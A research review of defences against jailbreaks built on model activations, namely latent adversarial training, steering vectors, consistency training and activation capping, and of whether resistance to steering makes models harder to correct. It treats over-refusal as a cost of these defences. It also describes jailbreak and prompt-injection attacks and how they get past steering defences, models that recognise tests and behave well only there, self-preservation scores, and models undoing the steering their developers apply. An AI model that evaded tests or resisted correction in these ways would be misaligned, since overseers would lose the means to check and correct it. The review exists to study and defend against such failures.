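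The table shows the main comparison, which includes the other methods, for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show the average harmfulness of answers on a scale from 0 to 100, not an attack success rate. The last column shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Optimised strings | Requests disguised with code | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
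| None | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| ReFAT | 6.2 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.1 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 4.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

All five methods stopped most attacks with optimised strings. Only the target-free method was much help against requests disguised with code, perhaps because its search had found perturbations that lead to coding answers. ReFAT and DeepRefusal performed about equally well, so removing the refusal direction at random places or adding harmful prefills had no clear benefit against these attacks. The results for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are broadly similar, although the target-free method was not the best against every attack on Llama.

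### The cost in over-refusal

Targeted LAT almost quadrupled over-refusal in Qwen and raised it from 10.0% to 38.4% in Llama-3-8B. The target-free method raised it less, to about twice the original rate in both models. In Mistral-7B, over-refusal was low throughout, and the target-free method did slightly worse than ReFAT.

Denoising theory suggests why some over-refusal is hard to avoid. A perturbation may move a harmful request's hidden state close to the unperturbed state of a harmless request about a sensitive subject. A model trained to refuse from that state may also refuse the harmless request, unless it can find other evidence of what the user asked. Stronger perturbations should make this worse, and Chen and colleagues found that above a certain strength, over-refusal rose clearly while robustness to jailbreaks declined slightly.

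The target-free result may also be optimistic, because Chen and colleagues' training data included 1,000 harmless requests from the same benchmark they later used to measure over-refusal. The test requests were different but of the same type.

Other papers report conflicting results on whether LAT makes models refuse more harmless requests. Hu and colleagues used XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They found that Llama-3-8B's compliance fell from 66% to 44% after LAT. Yu and colleagues used part of the same set and found a slight rise, from 97% to 98%. These two papers' results differ by 31 points even for the original model, so they must have selected or scored the requests differently. Sheshadri and colleagues also found almost no loss of compliance, but they generated their own harmless requests and counted refusals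 by searching for stock phrases. A compliance rate after LAT is therefore meaningful only when compared with the original model's rate on the same test.

### Safe answers that may not be coherent

Most of these experiments test whether a model produces harmful content when it receives a jailbreak prompt. A model can pass by writing nonsense as well as by refusing.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared several defences on four models and scored the answers for fluency as well as safety. One defence, Circuit Breakers, trains a model so that its internal representation of harmful content no longer resembles the original. In three of the four models, this defence reduced the fluency of answers to harmful requests to nearly zero. Much of that output would have passed a test that measured only harmfulness.

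Latent adversarial training (LAT) was safer than Assogba and colleagues' steering method in three of the four models, when each method was at its safest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT lowered the average score for fluency, knowledge and instruction following more. LAT also sets the balance between safety and these abilities during training, while a steering defence can be turned up or down afterwards. The comparison is useful because Assogba and colleagues did not invent LAT. However, they too attacked the models with text rather than perturbed activations.

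Chen and colleagues came closest to training for coherence. For harmless requests, they trained the perturbed model to match the predictions that the original model makes without a perturbation, using the loss

KL( p_original(next token) ‖ p_trained(next token, with v_k added) )

averaged over the original model's own answer. (KL-then-steer, which a later section covers, uses a similar idea.) This is recovery training in the broad sense, with an undisturbed copy of the model as the expert. But the helpfulness scores that Chen and colleagues report describe ordinary use, so they don't show whether the model can answer a harmless question while someone is perturbing it.

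The method also trains the model only to resist perturbations. The original model writes all the text, so the perturbed model gets no practice at correcting itself after producing the off-topic words that a strong perturbation would cause.

A proper test could start with the four copies of Qwen from the exposure experiment. One could steer each copy while it answered everyday questions, as McKenzie and colleagues did, using directions absent from the training. If the copies trained on many perturbations stayed on topic more often, or returned to it more successfully, exposure would have improved coherence as well as refusals. If the copies differed only in how often they refused, the training would have done little more than make refusals more robust.

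### Other directions and strengths

Even when perturbations are limited to added vectors, training covers only a small part of what an attacker could do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover local directions around the model's normal states, while jailbreaks may move those states in more complicated ways.

They also trained each direction at a single strength, 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama and Mistral. LAT, as Casper and colleagues describe it, allows perturbations of any length up to ε, but the search tends to use the full length because the loss usually keeps rising as δ grows. One might expect a model that can handle a direction at full strength to handle it at half strength too, and a model that can handle two directions separately to handle their sum.

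Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives reasons to doubt both of the hypothesis's assumptions, that a direction in activation space represents a concept and that the vector's length represents the concept's intensity. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

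Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave like this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors do. But an attacker with access to the activations could run the same kind of optimisation. They might find a vector that is harmless at the strength used in training but harmful at another, or two vectors that the model resists separately but not together. Tests of a trained model should therefore include directions used in training, at new strengths and in new combinations, as well as new directions.

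## Whether the robustness extends from refusals to values and character

Most training experiments on perturbed activations measured how often a model refused harmful requests. But a model also expresses its values when it tells users that they are wrong or encourages a lonely user to call a friend. Training could make refusals far more reliable without affecting honesty or kindness.

### What the evidence would have to show

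To show that a model's values have become more robust, an experiment would have to find that the model makes the same choices in situations unlike its training examples, and keeps making them when researchers perturb its text or activations. The test should include situations where the model ought to help, because a model that refuses everything would also make stable choices.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) met part of this standard. They trained three small models to take on 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. A larger model wrote answers in character, and the small models learned to prefer these to their own. The small models then wrote 12,000 texts in character, including descriptions of themselves and conversations with a copy of themselves, and were trained on those too.

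Models' descriptions of their own personality are unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without announcing its choice, gave it a real user's request, and had a judge model infer the trait from the answer. They ranked about 150 traits from 25,000 such choices. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three learned the loving character. Traits opposed to that character fell in the rankings, although the written descriptions of it focused on desired behaviour.

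Another of their tests resembles recovery from bad text. The original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had not trained on their own texts. The extra texts evidently helped the models return to character, but some of the gain may simply come from more training, since no comparison model trained on the same amount of other text.

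A classifier can recognise a sarcastic or poetic answer by its style, so these results are better evidence of a stable style than of stable values. Nothing in the method makes it work better for good characters than for bad ones. The tests also used only text, so they don't show whether the character would persist if the activations were perturbed.

### Latent Personality Alignment

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied latent adversarial training directly to character. Their method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), uses 66 statements from a public collection of personality questionnaire items. Each describes an undesirable form of agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability, such as "I insult people". The model is prompted to say whether each statement applies to it, and the correct answer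 is always "I do not agree with this statement".

During training, the worst-case perturbation pushes the model towards agreeing, and the weight updates train it to disagree anyway. Merzouk and colleagues perturbed the embeddings and four deeper layers, and trained only a LoRA adapter. Training Qwen3-8B took 30 steps, each with 16 rounds of search and four weight updates, and finished within minutes on one GPU. Standard LAT, by comparison, used 4,947 harmful requests, plus 165,297 harmless ones to preserve the model's abilities.

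The training data contain no harmful requests, yet the attack success rate against Qwen on HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and factual accuracy hardly changed. In Llama-3-8B, LPA did about as well as LAT against jailbreaks and worse against direct requests. This is still impressive because LAT used HarmBench requests in training.

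Mistral-7B is a useful third case because it refuses much less to begin with. After eight training steps with settings carried over from Qwen, the success rate of direct requests fell from 79% to 33%. The success rate of attacks with optimised strings fell from 78% to 3%, but that of attacks in which another language model rewrites the request fell only from 73% to 25%.

A low attack success rate could simply mean that the model had become more likely to refuse any prompt. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, which they chose because common models tend to refuse them.

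| Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Original model | 53% |
| After LPA | 66% |
| After standard LAT | 99% |

They conclude that LPA does not work merely by amplifying refusal, since the two trained models would then behave alike. The comparison shows that LPA distinguishes harmful from harmless requests much better than this version of LAT. But the original model answered 47% of the harmless prompts and the LPA model only 34%, a drop of more than a quarter, so some of its safety may well come from a greater general tendency to refuse.

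LPA also looks better next to the 99% than it might next to a more typical LAT result. In the comparison by Chen, Wang and colleagues, another Qwen model still answered most harmless requests after targeted LAT, though the test was much easier.

### How much of the effect is about values

If training a model to reject bad traits also stops it from helping poisoners, refusal might be part of a broader character that training can strengthen as a whole. Merzouk and colleagues similarly suggest that good personality traits and harm avoidance may share structure in the activations. Their ablations, which repeated the training with other statements or answers, make this less plausible.

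In the inverted version, the model learned to agree with bad traits and disagree with good ones, but its attack success rate also eventually fell to a low level. If the values in the statements were responsible for the effect, this model should have become more willing to do harm. The rate also eventually fell to a low level after training with randomly shuffled answers, with statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests and sociability, and with all 3,767 statements in the collection.

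These versions became safer but suffered a severe loss of ability. When Merzouk and colleagues compared the models at the point where each reached an attack success rate of 5% or less, the main version scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short form of the MMLU knowledge test. A badly damaged model may fail to give harmful instructions for the same reason that it fails to answer exam questions, so a low attack success rate alone is no evidence of good values here. The difference in ability is the evidence, because it shows that the choice of statements and answers matters.

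Another possible explanation for that difference is that every correct answer in the main version is a rejection, and rejecting a statement about oneself may be close to refusing a request. Adding good traits, with agreement as the correct answer, should have strengthened a good character, but it made the model less capable and no safer. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that rejecting bad traits changes the activations in a narrower way than embracing good ones, but they stress that they haven't tested this. They propose comparing the direction that LPA trains with the direction that controls refusal.

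A simpler experiment would train a model only to disagree with good traits, such as "I love to help others". If that model refused harmful requests just as reliably and kept its abilities, the habit of rejection would explain the result. If it became more harmful, or lost its abilities as the inverted model did, the content of the statements would matter more than the words "I disagree".

Merzouk and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model learned to refuse because of a stock refusal sentence in its training prompt, which was offered in case a question conflicted with its values. Without that sentence, the attack success rate on direct requests was still only 4%. Larger perturbations during training lowered attack success further, with little gain beyond a length of 1, so the perturbations do seem to contribute.

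After training, they measured the model's refusals and general abilities, but not whether it had become more agreeable, conscientious or calm. They didn't steer its activations either. The revealed-preference test would be an obvious addition, because it could show whether the main version changed the model's choices in ordinary conversations and whether the inverted version changed them in the opposite direction.

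### Pushing towards a bad trait so that the weights need not learn it

Preventative steering also adds a vector during training, but it is meant to keep fine-tuning data from giving a model a bad trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a steering vector made by contrasting answers that show a trait with answers that show its opposite. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes adding this vector to one layer at every token throughout fine-tuning, then using the model without it.

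Pushing a model towards evil during fine-tuning can keep it from becoming evil, because the push supplies a shift that the weights would otherwise learn. Suppose one number measures how evil the model's state is. The model starts at 0, and the fine-tuning data fit best at 5, so ordinary fine-tuning moves it to 5. With a constant push of 5, the model already fits the data, so training doesn't need to change the weights, and the model returns to 0 when the push is removed. With a push of 8, training has to shift the model by −3 to fit the data, so it ends up at −3 when the push is removed.

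Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B roughly agree with this picture. The training signal moved activations towards the evil direction without a push, but away from it with a push of strength 2, and after training the activations lay further from it than they had originally. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's evil score was about 92 after ordinary fine-tuning on evil data, 63 with a push of strength 1, 33 with strength 2 and 3 with strength 9. But movement along the evil direction doesn't fully explain the defence, which weakened but did not disappear when Grant and colleagues removed the training signal along that direction.

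The push can also prevent a model from learning harmless things. In one test, all the evil answers were in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote 99% of its text in capitals, but with a push of strength 2 it wrote only 51% that way. Stronger pushes almost completely prevented it from learning either the evil behaviour or the capitals. The method also doesn't work for every trait. It reduced a hallucination score only from 99 to 86.

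Preventative steering and recovery training differ in their targets. Recovery training applies the push while training the model towards good behaviour, so the weights have to learn to counteract it. Preventative steering applies the push while training on data that shows the bad behaviour, so the weights don't have to learn the trait. In the one-number example, the model trained with a push of 8 ends at −3. If an attacker later adds the same push, the model goes to 5, where the bad data would have put it without steering. Preventative steering may therefore protect a model's ordinary character but leave the model fully exposed to the vector used in training. Adding the vector back after training would test this.

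The method provides some evidence about values beyond refusals. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) studies models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as giving subtly wrong legal advice, and then behave badly on unrelated topics. After training on the bad legal advice, 25% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to open-ended questions outside the training topic were misaligned, compared with 1% when a push towards evil was active during training. Across four datasets, the push reduced misaligned answers by 97% on average and also made the models more coherent.

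The same push towards evil did damage in reinforcement learning. Without it, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics problems. With a weak push the model stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning has to write its own training answers, here while being steered towards evil, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the data supply the answers.

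Refusals are a poor guide to how preventative steering affects a trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on data that encouraged hallucination while steering them towards it. In Llama, stronger steering made the model refuse more harmful requests, lowering the attack success rate from 61% to 22%, but the hallucination score stayed at about 95%. Fine-tuning on this data seems to have damaged refusals, and steering may mainly have prevented that damage.

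For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate on HarmBench was 48% with and without the push, but compliance with another set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. The hallucination result was similar in all three of their models.

### Teaching a model to think as if the misleading words were absent

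Consistency training comes closer to recovery training, because it uses the model's own undisturbed behaviour as the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of it. Both pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that they like a wrong answer or a role-play story around a harmful request.

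In the output-level version, the original model answers the clean prompt, and training teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. In activation consistency training, the model instead has to reproduce its internal state:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

The vector h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. The average covers all layers and every token in the ending that the two prompts share. Irpan and colleagues left out the earlier tokens because matching activations there made training unstable.

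They first checked that restoring the clean state would help. When they copied activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it read the wrapped prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying them at only one layer gave 65%. Activation consistency training is meant to produce the same effect by changing the weights, much as a denoising autoencoder learns to recover a clean input from a corrupted one.

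The table shows results for two models, as percentages. The first column comes from training against sycophancy, and the other two come from separate training against jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 67.8 | 76.4 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, activations | 80.1 | 56.3 | 100.0 |
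| Gemma 3 27B, outputs | 79.5 | 11.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 86.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activations | 86.7 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, outputs | 89.2 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

The two versions did about equally well against sycophancy. Against jailbreaks, the output-level version was far more effective but made the models refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues had expected the activation-level version either to fail outright or to do much better than the output-level one, and they acknowledge that they were wrong.

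The versions also work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, output training made behaviour more consistent while the activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to behave well from a disturbed state without restoring the clean one. This suggests that distance to the clean state is a poor measure of success for recovery training.

Sycophancy is a better test of values than another set of harmful requests, because the model has to be honest when the user would prefer otherwise. The models were trained on one group of question sets and tested on another, so the improvement carried over to new subject matter. But both groups used the same kind of misleading cue. These experiments also don't show whether a model would stay honest if someone steered its activations towards agreement.

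Consistency training, like any training towards a model's own undisturbed answers, also copies the flaws in those answers, so Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model had behaved well on the clean prompt. People also have to decide which cues are irrelevant. For example, a model should not ignore a user's mention of being fourteen.

### Correcting the state while the model runs

Another approach leaves the weights alone and corrects the activations whenever they stray. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from others it can play. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for its normal answers. They call the result the Assistant Axis.

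Activation capping sets a minimum τ on the state's component along this axis:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a state with a component of 3 along v gets 2v added, which brings the component to 5. A state with a component of 7 stays as it is, whereas ordinary steering would shift both states.

Lu and colleagues capped eight of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token. This reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The jailbreaks worked 65 to 89% of the time without capping, so roughly 30% would still work with it.

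The case studies go beyond refusals. In long conversations with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved away from its usual character until it endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. In another conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions, but it responded more cautiously with capping. These are only a few selected conversations, but they cover behaviour that a refusal benchmark would miss.

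They also contain an example of recovery without training or capping. A jailbreak prompt to act as a broker of inside information moved Qwen's state far from the Assistant end of the axis. Later requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought it back. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier in the conversation. This fits a broader pattern in which a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message.

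The axis measures how much a model resembles its usual self, which is not quite the same as how good it is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon tended to produce more harmful answers. A cap also does nothing about a perturbation perpendicular to the axis. For example, if someone steers a model towards flattery with such a vector, the component along the axis doesn't change at the layer where they add it.

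Capping has two advantages over recovery training. It acts on every token for as long as a disturbance lasts, and a developer can adjust it without retraining. But it protects a model only while the operator keeps it switched on, and someone who can add steering vectors to the model's activations can usually remove the cap too. With recovery training, the resistance is in the model's weights.

### Training on a wider range of situations

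LPA relies on a few statements about character generalising. The opposite approach is to include the important situations in training. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for this with an analogy from vision. A network trained to recognise forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, may do poorly with six, and may fail completely on a wooden fork with two tines seen from below. The essay likens this last case to training a chatbot and hoping it would run the world well.

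The essay recommends training on a wider range of decisions and circumstances. A model might practise responding when a user argues persuasively that it should copy its weights out of its developer's control, or when it realises that it could manipulate people for what it thinks is their own good. Varying the length, wording and setting of these examples should make it harder for the model to learn their superficial features. The essay suggests that including a small proportion of them could help with little downside.

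It includes no experiment, but Kaczér and colleagues provide some support for the general idea. They mixed 5% of ordinary instruction-following examples into the narrow data that produced broad misalignment. They excluded refusals and chose answers that an aligned model was likely to give and misaligned ones were unlikely to give. Misaligned answers to general questions fell by 94% on average, and the model still learned the narrow task, so ordinary helpful answers were enough to preserve much of its broader behaviour. Hu and colleagues used varied prompts against jailbreaks, and these also protected models in a way that training on perturbed embeddings did not.

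The essay itself raises a serious objection. Suppose most of a model's training rewards the ruthless pursuit of power, and a few final examples teach it to conclude that it would never seek power. A capable reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that the examples were wrong about its goals. Broader training would then have produced false confidence. According to the essay, broader training should work better when the rest of the model's training supports the same values as the examples.

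A different objection is that a model may learn to recognise tests. Real decisions about whether to escape human control are rare, so developers have to invent them, and the invented dilemmas may share a feature that a model can detect. Training would then reward the model for behaving well when it detects that feature. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests, always behaves well when it does, and otherwise behaves well half the time. It would behave well in 97.5% of tests but only 50% of real cases. Training on more dilemmas of the same kind would raise the test score without improving behaviour in real cases.

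Grant and colleagues found that behaviour can become tied to the training context in this way. Their models trained with a defence still showed some evil behaviour, but most of it disappeared when they changed the system prompt from the one used in training. Good behaviour can presumably depend on such a cue too. LPA is a partial counterexample, since its effect on refusals carried over from a personality questionnaire to ordinary requests with a different system prompt.

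Varying the circumstances only helps if it removes the cue the model relies on. Developers could take situations from real use, where possible, and change a single decision in each. They could also leave whole kinds of decision out of training, such as every decision about money or about the model's own survival, and test the model on those. To check for test recognition, they could find the direction in the activations that separates invented situations from real ones, then remove it while the model makes the held-out decisions. If the model's choices got worse but its answers stayed coherent, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

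## Whether trained resistance makes models harder to correct

Developers also change activations on purpose, to test their models and make them safer. A model trained to undo perturbations may undo these changes too. McKenzie and colleagues raise this concern about the self-correction they observed under steering, because a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering.

The training objective treats every push to the model's internal state the same way, regardless of who added it or why. When the model is trained to recover its own undisturbed answer, any flaws in that answer also become harder to steer away. For example, if a model agrees with users' mistaken suggestions 71% of the time, recovery training on such questions would teach it to keep doing so while a developer steers it towards honesty.

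### What developers would lose

One useful kind of steering defends AI agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, computed a direction from pairs of episodes that differ in whether the model follows the hidden instruction. While the model reads a tool's output, the defence changes the state at every token of that output to

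h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, σ is the usual spread of states along it, and α is the strength. The formula restores the state's original length, so the push only rotates it. The defence acts on all of the tool's output, so it has no detector for an attacker to fool.

The table shows results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out tasks. The last column gives the harmless tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed without the defence.

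| Model | Successful attacks, no defence (%) | Successful attacks, with defence (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

The defence is weaker when the attacker changes only a detail of the agent's tool call and not which tool it calls. In gpt-oss-20b, a search over different wordings broke the defence in 13 of 18 such cases, compared with 3 of 18 where the attacker wanted the agent to call a different tool.

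The push may also be barely strong enough to work. Russinovich tested the effect of making the activations at the injected instruction 25% longer, which shrinks the push to 80% of its relative size. Attacks on the details of a call then worked again on web pages. Attackers can't easily exploit this, since the best text Russinovich found lengthened the activations by only about 1%. But a model that had learned to cancel a fifth of the push might become vulnerable to the same attacks.

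Steering can also restore honesty. On MASK, a test in which models are told to lie about facts they know, pushing activations along a single honesty direction raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The same direction, computed from the original model, also worked on a copy that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, raising its score from 46.2% to 79.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently left the direction usable, but recovery training would work directly against such steering.

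Other defences steer the model only when a request looks dangerous. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several, including CAST, which checks the activations for a trigger pattern, and SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to determine when to steer the model towards refusal.

The loss might be hardest to notice in testing. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B scored differently because it recognised it was being tested. Removing the direction for test awareness hardly changed its self-preservation score. Pushing the other way lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so steering could affect the result. In a recovery-trained model, both interventions might leave the score unchanged, and the testers could wrongly conclude that test awareness doesn't matter.

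Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, steering the model to suppress its awareness of being tested made it more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. If the model had cancelled the steering, it would have seemed less willing to cooperate with misuse than it was.

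### Whether steering will stop working anyway

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that stronger models could resist steering even without recovery training. If so, the training reduces developers' ability to steer models by less than it seems. Steering works only when it is strong enough that the model doesn't recover but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. This range may shrink, perhaps to nothing, as models get better at understanding their own text.

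The essay includes a small experiment that pushed Google's Gemma 3 models towards saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. It did this using the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk", and used five simple programming questions to measure the damage to the models' other abilities. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while still programming reasonably well, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. Two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

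This is weak evidence for a general decline. The experiment used a very simple steering method, and the essay's author suspects that making a model state a specific falsehood is unusually hard. Larger models may also store well-known facts more redundantly. Suppressing test awareness does require making a model believe something false, but the model probably holds its belief that it is being tested less firmly than a fact about birds. One commenter objected that steering methods could improve along with the models. The author replied that safety would then depend on continually finding better methods, which is worse than having one that keeps working.

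Larger experiments show no consistent decline with size. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger models and fitted this curve:

effect = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42 × size)

The curve has three adjustable numbers and the paper covers three models, so a good fit is weak evidence about other sizes. Even this curve levels off above zero. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in Pythia, an older family of open models. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the 160-million-parameter model to 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, although it stopped rising after 2.8 billion parameters.

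*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) measured a clearly positive steering effect in all five models it tested with 24 to 72 billion parameters. CounterSteer also worked in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 106 billion. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent steering, though steering could still fail in more capable models.

### Training coherence while keeping steering effective

A developer might accept some resistance if the model resisted only harmful pushes and still responded to useful ones. The best-known attempt to separate the intended effects of steering from its side effects is KL-then-steer. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat in *Steering Without Side Effects*, aiming to steer the model towards caution without making its ordinary answers worse.

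1. They collected sentences about bad concepts, such as crime, and harmless ones, such as tennis. The average difference between the activations for 5 to 10 pairs of sentences gave a steering vector v. They kept only concepts whose vectors had made the model misbehave in early tests.
2. For each small batch of training examples, they picked a vector at random and multiplied it by a random strength k, which could be positive or negative. They left about one batch in eight unsteered.
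3. They added kv to the activations of the model in training and gave it harmless requests. The training taught this steered model to make the same predictions as the original model without steering, using the loss KL( p_trained(next token, with kv added) ‖ p_original(next token) ).
4. After training, they steered the model towards caution with a different vector, computed from good and bad answers to harmful requests. They could add it to every request or only to those that a classifier flagged.

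The table compares the trained model with the original. Answer quality is the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Prefills that succeeded (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
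| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.5, steering lowered the original model's answer quality by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20. At 0.75, both models were equally robust to attacks. The trained one still wrote better answers, but even its quality fell by 1.46 points. This is direct evidence that recovery training can improve coherence while steering is active, an effect that most experiments on perturbed activations didn't measure.

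The safety gains from steering were small. Stickland and colleagues say that their best method prevented 44% of jailbreaks, but that method also included preference training, which alone lowered the jailbreak success rate from 20.3% to 14.3%. According to their main table, combining it with steering lowered the rate to 13.5%, about a third below the original. A version with a smaller preference-trained add-on reached 10.6%, about half the original rate, with an answer quality of 6.10.

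Steering only the requests flagged by Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, avoided the loss of quality even in the original model. But at a steering strength of 0.5, it left the jailbreak success rate almost unchanged, at 20.0%.

The same trained model also remained steerable for a different purpose. Stickland and colleagues tested it on questions about common misconceptions in which the user suggests an answer. Steering against sycophancy reduced how often the original model chose the suggested answer from 71% to 41%, and how often the trained model did from 68% to 35%. Accuracy rose from 28% to 41% in the trained model and from 28% to 37% in the original. The trained model's answer quality stayed at 6.61, so the training had not made this correction harder.

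Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that their loss should, in theory, weaken the effect of steering on every behaviour. They explain that steering still works on jailbreak prompts because the training used ordinary questions, which look very different. A model trained with KL-then-steer therefore stays steerable partly because the training doesn't generalise to jailbreak prompts. Training on a wider range of prompts might make coherence more robust but useful steering less effective.

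Attackers could probably exploit the same gap. The training teaches the model to ignore vectors linked to crime when someone asks an ordinary question, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse a harmful request when those vectors are applied. Stickland and colleagues steered the trained model only towards safer behaviour, so their results show that it stays coherent under steering but not whether it resists hostile steering.

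Adding such resistance is possible in principle. The target-free method described earlier combines a similar loss on harmless requests with training to refuse harmful ones under perturbation. This training is unlikely to weaken a developer's push towards refusal, since both favour refusing. It might weaken a push to reduce over-refusal more, especially on harmless requests that resemble the harmful training examples.

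### A separate channel for control

Developers could also control a model without perturbing its activations. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built such a control into a three-billion-parameter model called Mancelle-3B during pretraining. They start from the observation that an ordinary language model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

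The sum runs over features f of the coming text, such as whether it resembles Wikipedia or Reddit. Suppose a rude reply is 90% likely in the Reddit style and 1% likely in the Wikipedia style. If the text makes the model 10% confident that it is continuing a Reddit page, the probability of rudeness is about 10%. An attacker who raises that confidence to 90% raises the probability of rudeness to 81%. If the operator sets f to "Wikipedia" through a separate input, the probability of rudeness stays at 1%.

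Castillo and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to label each stretch of training text with features from a vocabulary of 844 groups. One network reads these labels, and a second network, which writes the text, can read the first one's output but can't change it. They also spliced documents together to make the preceding text a less reliable guide, so that the model would depend more on the labels. In use, the model predicts the labels for the next stretch itself, and the operator can blend in others to steer it.

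To test the control, researchers steered Mancelle-3B towards various concepts and let attackers add text to the request to remove those concepts from the output. After an automated search for the best wording, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B, which was given the concept in a prompt, kept 26%. A fairer comparison is a Pythia model that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow such prompts. It kept 85% of its score, and scored higher than Mancelle-3B both before and after the attack. But when attackers could optimise continuous input vectors instead of words, the Pythia model kept 33% of its score and Mancelle-3B kept 81%.

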